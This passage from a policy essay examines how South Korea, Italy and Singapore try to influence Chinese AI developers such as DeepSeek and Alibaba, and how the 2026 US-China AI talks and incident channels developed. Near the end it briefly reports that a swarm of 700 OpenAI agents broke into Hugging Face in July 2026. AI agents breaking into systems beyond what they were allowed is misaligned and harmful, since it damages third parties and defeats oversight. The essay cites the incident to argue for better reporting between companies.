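Besides inviting Chinese developers to meetings, a middle power can regulate their products, build on them or test them, and some of these methods bring quicker results. In February 2025, for example, DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores while the country's privacy regulator investigated it. DeepSeek had not signed anything at the summit South Korea co-hosted nine months earlier. The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI directly, which raises the question of what a third country adds.

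### South Korea's and Italy's cases against DeepSeek

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025 to ask how its chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek appointed a representative in the country on 10 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. On 15 February it accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

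The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, but stopped on 10 April, during the investigation. The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete those prompts and find a proper legal basis for sending data abroad. By then, DeepSeek had given users a way to keep their prompts out of its training data. Downloads resumed on 28 April, ten weeks after they had stopped.

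This case shows leverage in the full sense, because the commission had a say over whether Koreans could install the app, DeepSeek wanted them to, and the changes DeepSeek made addressed the commission's complaints. It even reaches the fifth step of the scale in a small way, since DeepSeek interrupted a release in one country and changed which data it could use for training.

But the commission regulates privacy and has no authority to ask whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The suspension also didn't stop Koreans from downloading DeepSeek's weights from foreign websites.

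South Korea has since given itself wider powers through its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks, and large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

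DeepSeek was less cooperative with Italy at first. When the Italian data-protection authority questioned it in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June because it thought DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its chatbot could make things up. It closed that case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings, in a decision made public in January 2026. Italian law allows fines of up to €10 million for breaking such commitments, whereas Zhipu has paid no penalty for failing to publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

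Both countries won changes that cost DeepSeek little. Suppose an app is worth $4 million a year to its maker in one country. A threat to remove it would make the company spend $200,000 on better privacy controls, but would not make it delay its next model by three months if the delay would cost $50 million worldwide. Fifteen countries of the same size could together threaten $60 million a year, and the delay would then cost less than losing those markets. A middle power that wants costly safety measures therefore needs partners, and hosts are good at recruiting them.

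### Singapore's use of Qwen

Singapore works more closely with Alibaba than its conference lists suggest. AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, develops the SEA-LION family of models for Southeast Asian languages under a S$70 million national language-model programme. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba helped train it, and AI Singapore supplied regional language data.

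The partnership gives Singaporean engineers better access to the people who build Qwen than a three-day meeting would. They can report faults in the model and ask for changes. Alibaba has a reason to listen, since a government project is good advertising for Qwen in Indonesia or Thailand. But AI Singapore is not known to have asked Alibaba for a safety test or made one a condition of the partnership.

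Singapore would also find it hard to insist, because it uses the published weights for free and has no payment to withhold. It could switch to another company's model, as it has done before, but Alibaba would lose only some publicity and some help with regional languages. A government can add safeguards to its own copy of an open-weight model, which protects its users but doesn't change what Alibaba releases to everyone else.

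The partnership makes Singapore somewhat dependent on Alibaba, though less than a subscription would, because the downloaded version will keep working whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides. Access to the next version is less certain, since China's commerce ministry has discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Singapore might also have to defend or replace the model, which a national project relies on, if the United States acted on its accusation against Alibaba. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, as Lim and Kok report. China called the accusation groundless.

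Singapore's government says its strategy is to use AI well. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who spoke at a forum on China that September, said the country should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic and social value, according to Lee. He compared this with Singapore's rise as a financial centre, which did not depend on a large home market. Companies came because they could do business there with confidence. Banks that want to operate in Singapore also have to follow its rules. A similar requirement for AI products would give Singapore more influence over Alibaba than building on Qwen does.

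### Tests that need no permission

Public testing bodies can examine a Chinese company's open-weight models without an invitation, as the American centre CAISI has done with models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. A middle power with enough skilled staff and computing capacity could do the same, even if every Chinese developer declined its invitations to dialogues.

Singapore and South Korea have cooperated on testing AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information during ordinary tasks. In such a test, an agent might have to answer a customer's email using a folder that also holds other customers' passport numbers. The testers check whether it finishes the task and whether any of those numbers appear in the reply. An agent can fail even if its underlying model would refuse a direct request for a passport number, because the task contains no such request.

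A joint test affects a Chinese developer only if it covers that developer's model and somebody acts on the result. Testers can run an agent based on Qwen on their own computers. A commercial agent such as Zhipu's AutoGLM is harder to test, because much of its behaviour depends on the company's software and servers, which the company can change soon after the test. Joint tests also usually take place after a model's release, though the results can still influence the next model or lead a bank not to use the current one.

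In the speech that Lee reports, Tan said that countries should agree on when extra safeguards apply, especially once tests show that a model has crossed an important threshold. His examples included limiting who can use dangerous capabilities and which tools a model can access. These measures make sense for a model on a company's own servers, but most of them stop working once anyone can download the weights. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, and it requires either the developer's cooperation or a government that can compel it.

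Hosting and testing can support each other. If Singapore's testers find that a Qwen model leaks data, they are more likely to get a useful answer if they already know somebody at Alibaba, although just having an email address for the company would provide some of this benefit.

### What an office in Singapore gives the government

Several Chinese technology companies have large operations in Singapore, and TikTok and Ant International have their headquarters there. The Singaporean government can license and inspect these businesses' operations in the country, and fine them for what they do there. The case of Manus suggests that these powers give it little influence over their parent companies or their technology.

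Butterfly Effect, a company founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, makes the AI agent Manus. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, so it was formally a Singaporean company when Meta announced that December that it would buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

Beijing did not accept that description. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had stopped two of the company's founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. The Chinese government could do this because it had power over people and technology that had come from China, wherever the company was based.

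The case concerns ownership, so it is an imperfect test of influence over safety. Singapore didn't need Beijing's permission to set rules for how Manus's agent treated users in Singapore. But a company deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model would notice which government could cancel its sale and stop its founders from leaving China. If Singapore and Beijing made conflicting demands, being based in Singapore would give the company little protection.

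Singapore's financial rules offer a better opportunity. Lee reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, on common ways to identify AI agents and decide whether to trust them with payments. Tan said that questions about who authorised an agent's purchase, and who is responsible when it goes wrong, are "becoming requirements for commerce". If the authority made traceable authorisation a condition for agents that make payments in Singapore, Ant International would have to build it or lose the business. Ant's researcher at the 2026 conference might help to design the system, but the pressure to build it would come from the licence. That pressure would apply only to payments and would have little effect on whether an Ant model could help a hacker.

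### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The Chinese government has more power over Chinese developers than any foreign regulator does, so a foreign government that could persuade Beijing would have less need to reach the companies. The United States now has regular chances to try. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time.

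| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing | Trump and Xi discussed starting official talks |
| 20 September | New York | US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met vice-premier He Lifeng and proposed a system for reporting incidents |
| 24–26 September | Washington | The leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | Xi called for closer coordination on safety; the American side reported an understanding on military AI |
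| Mid-December | Miami | Fourth meeting of the year, planned for the G20 summit |

Reports differ on how firm the May agreement was. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to launch talks, the first on AI under the Trump administration. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalize it. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much the new consultation channels would achieve. An agreement in principle that left the details for later would fit all three accounts.

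The September agreement was more definite. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz notes that they had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

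Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises. He argued that the two sides could start without trusting each other, as long as they recognised that they shared some vulnerabilities. They could then name contacts, classify incidents by seriousness and agree on emergency procedures. These steps would help in a crisis, when either government might mistake an accident for an attack, but they would not require a company to make its models safer beforehand.

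The US government hoped that the Shenzhen meeting would go further. Nine days beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the part of the agenda closest to what safety researchers want from Alibaba or DeepSeek. If Chinese officials had learned a testing method at the meeting and required companies to use it, the talks would have influenced developers through the state.

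The published results were more limited. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no new arrangement for this. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

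Bessent made the clearest claim the next day, when he said the leaders had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Like the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, the understanding concerns armed forces and places no requirements on commercial developers. Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report mentions the exchange on testing that Bessent had predicted.

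So the official talks have not yet been shown to influence Chinese companies either. Much like the safety dialogues, they have started with subjects that are useful to both governments and require little of their companies.

### Whether Singapore's work reached the talks

The American and Chinese governments evidently did not need a third country to bring them together. All four leaders' meetings were or will be held in China or the United States, and Bessent met He at a bank's headquarters in New York. A host might still have helped by supplying ideas or people.

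The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends testing before release, which Bessent also wanted to discuss. But companies had been promising such tests since well before the first Singapore meeting, so his officials could have found the idea in many other places.

The dates also make it less likely that the idea for the incident channel came from Singapore. On 24 September, Tan called for agreements on reporting incidents, four days after Bessent announced his own proposal. Singapore's officials may have said the same thing earlier in private, but the Americans cannot have got the idea from Tan's speech.

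A more plausible connection is that Xue Lan or CAICT staff may have briefed Chinese negotiators on what they had heard in Singapore. This is a guess, because the reports on the talks name ministers and leaders but not the experts who prepared them. An equally plausible source is the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which no middle power runs.

The evidence would be stronger if an American or Chinese negotiator credited Singapore, or if a joint document used one of the Consensus's unusual terms, such as "areas of mutual interest", in the same sense. It would be stronger still if the two governments published a testing method that first appeared in Singapore.

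### China's own venues

Chinese companies can also discuss AI safety with foreigners without leaving China. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax have contributed to World Internet Conference reports, and executives from other developers have signed IDAIS statements in Beijing and Shanghai.

The Chinese government is also building a larger forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. A year later, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were pointing to AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai. They saw the partnerships as a sign that Beijing was gaining ground on Washington, so they had a reason to make them sound important.

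China has invited Singapore to take part in the new organisation. In September 2026 Singapore's government said it would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other international partners. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, had no common position on the organisation or on Pax Silica, a US-led AI coalition (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)).

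Membership could bring Singapore closer to Chinese officials and companies, but it would not give Singapore a host's control over the agenda and invitations. If Washington saw Singapore as part of a Chinese bloc, American companies might also be slower to accept its invitations.

Shanghai could probably attract more of the Chinese companies than Singapore, but it may have more trouble attracting their American rivals while American agencies are accusing Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying American models. An American venue would have similar trouble attracting Chinese companies. A third country is therefore most useful as a host when the aim is to bring competing companies together, and less useful to a government that only wants to talk to one company, such as Alibaba.

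### When official channels close

Supporters of hosting can answer that the good relations of 2026 may not last. Contact between the US and Chinese governments has often failed when it was most needed. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled or suspended eight channels, including military and climate talks, because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

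The present talks could end in a similar way. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip limits, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington to test the relationship. Tan made the case for countries like his when he said "we need communication channels that remain open, even when competition is intense".

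This is a good argument for having more than one channel, but it does not show that a middle power has to host the backup. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began several years before the 2022 suspension and was still going in 2026. Unofficial talks can continue through a diplomatic dispute whether they take place in Singapore, Washington or Beijing. A third country helps most if one government starts refusing visas or warning its experts not to travel to the other country.

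The case for a host is stronger for companies. Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the proposed alert system. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, told them that the system would do little to reduce competition because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

The companies' absence could also make incidents harder to handle. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. If a similar swarm entered Alibaba Cloud's systems, American officials could not tell Beijing what had happened until OpenAI told them, and Chinese officials would depend on Alibaba in the same way. Engineers at the two companies would be best able to stop the damage, but they might never have met and might not know whether they were allowed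 to talk to each other.

A host could prepare for this without any power over either company. Singapore could ask each developer to name an emergency contact, write a short form for reporting what an agent had done, and run a yearly exercise to see how long a warning takes to arrive. The companies would give up very little, and each would have a selfish reason to take part. If a warning took 30 hours to arrive in the first exercise and two hours in the third, Singapore could show that its meetings had changed how the companies worked.

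The existing meetings are a poor substitute for such an arrangement, because most of the Chinese participants changed between the two meetings and neither list of contributors includes DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. If the official channels closed in January, Singapore would have recent contacts at four large Chinese developers, but most of those contacts would have met their American counterparts only once.
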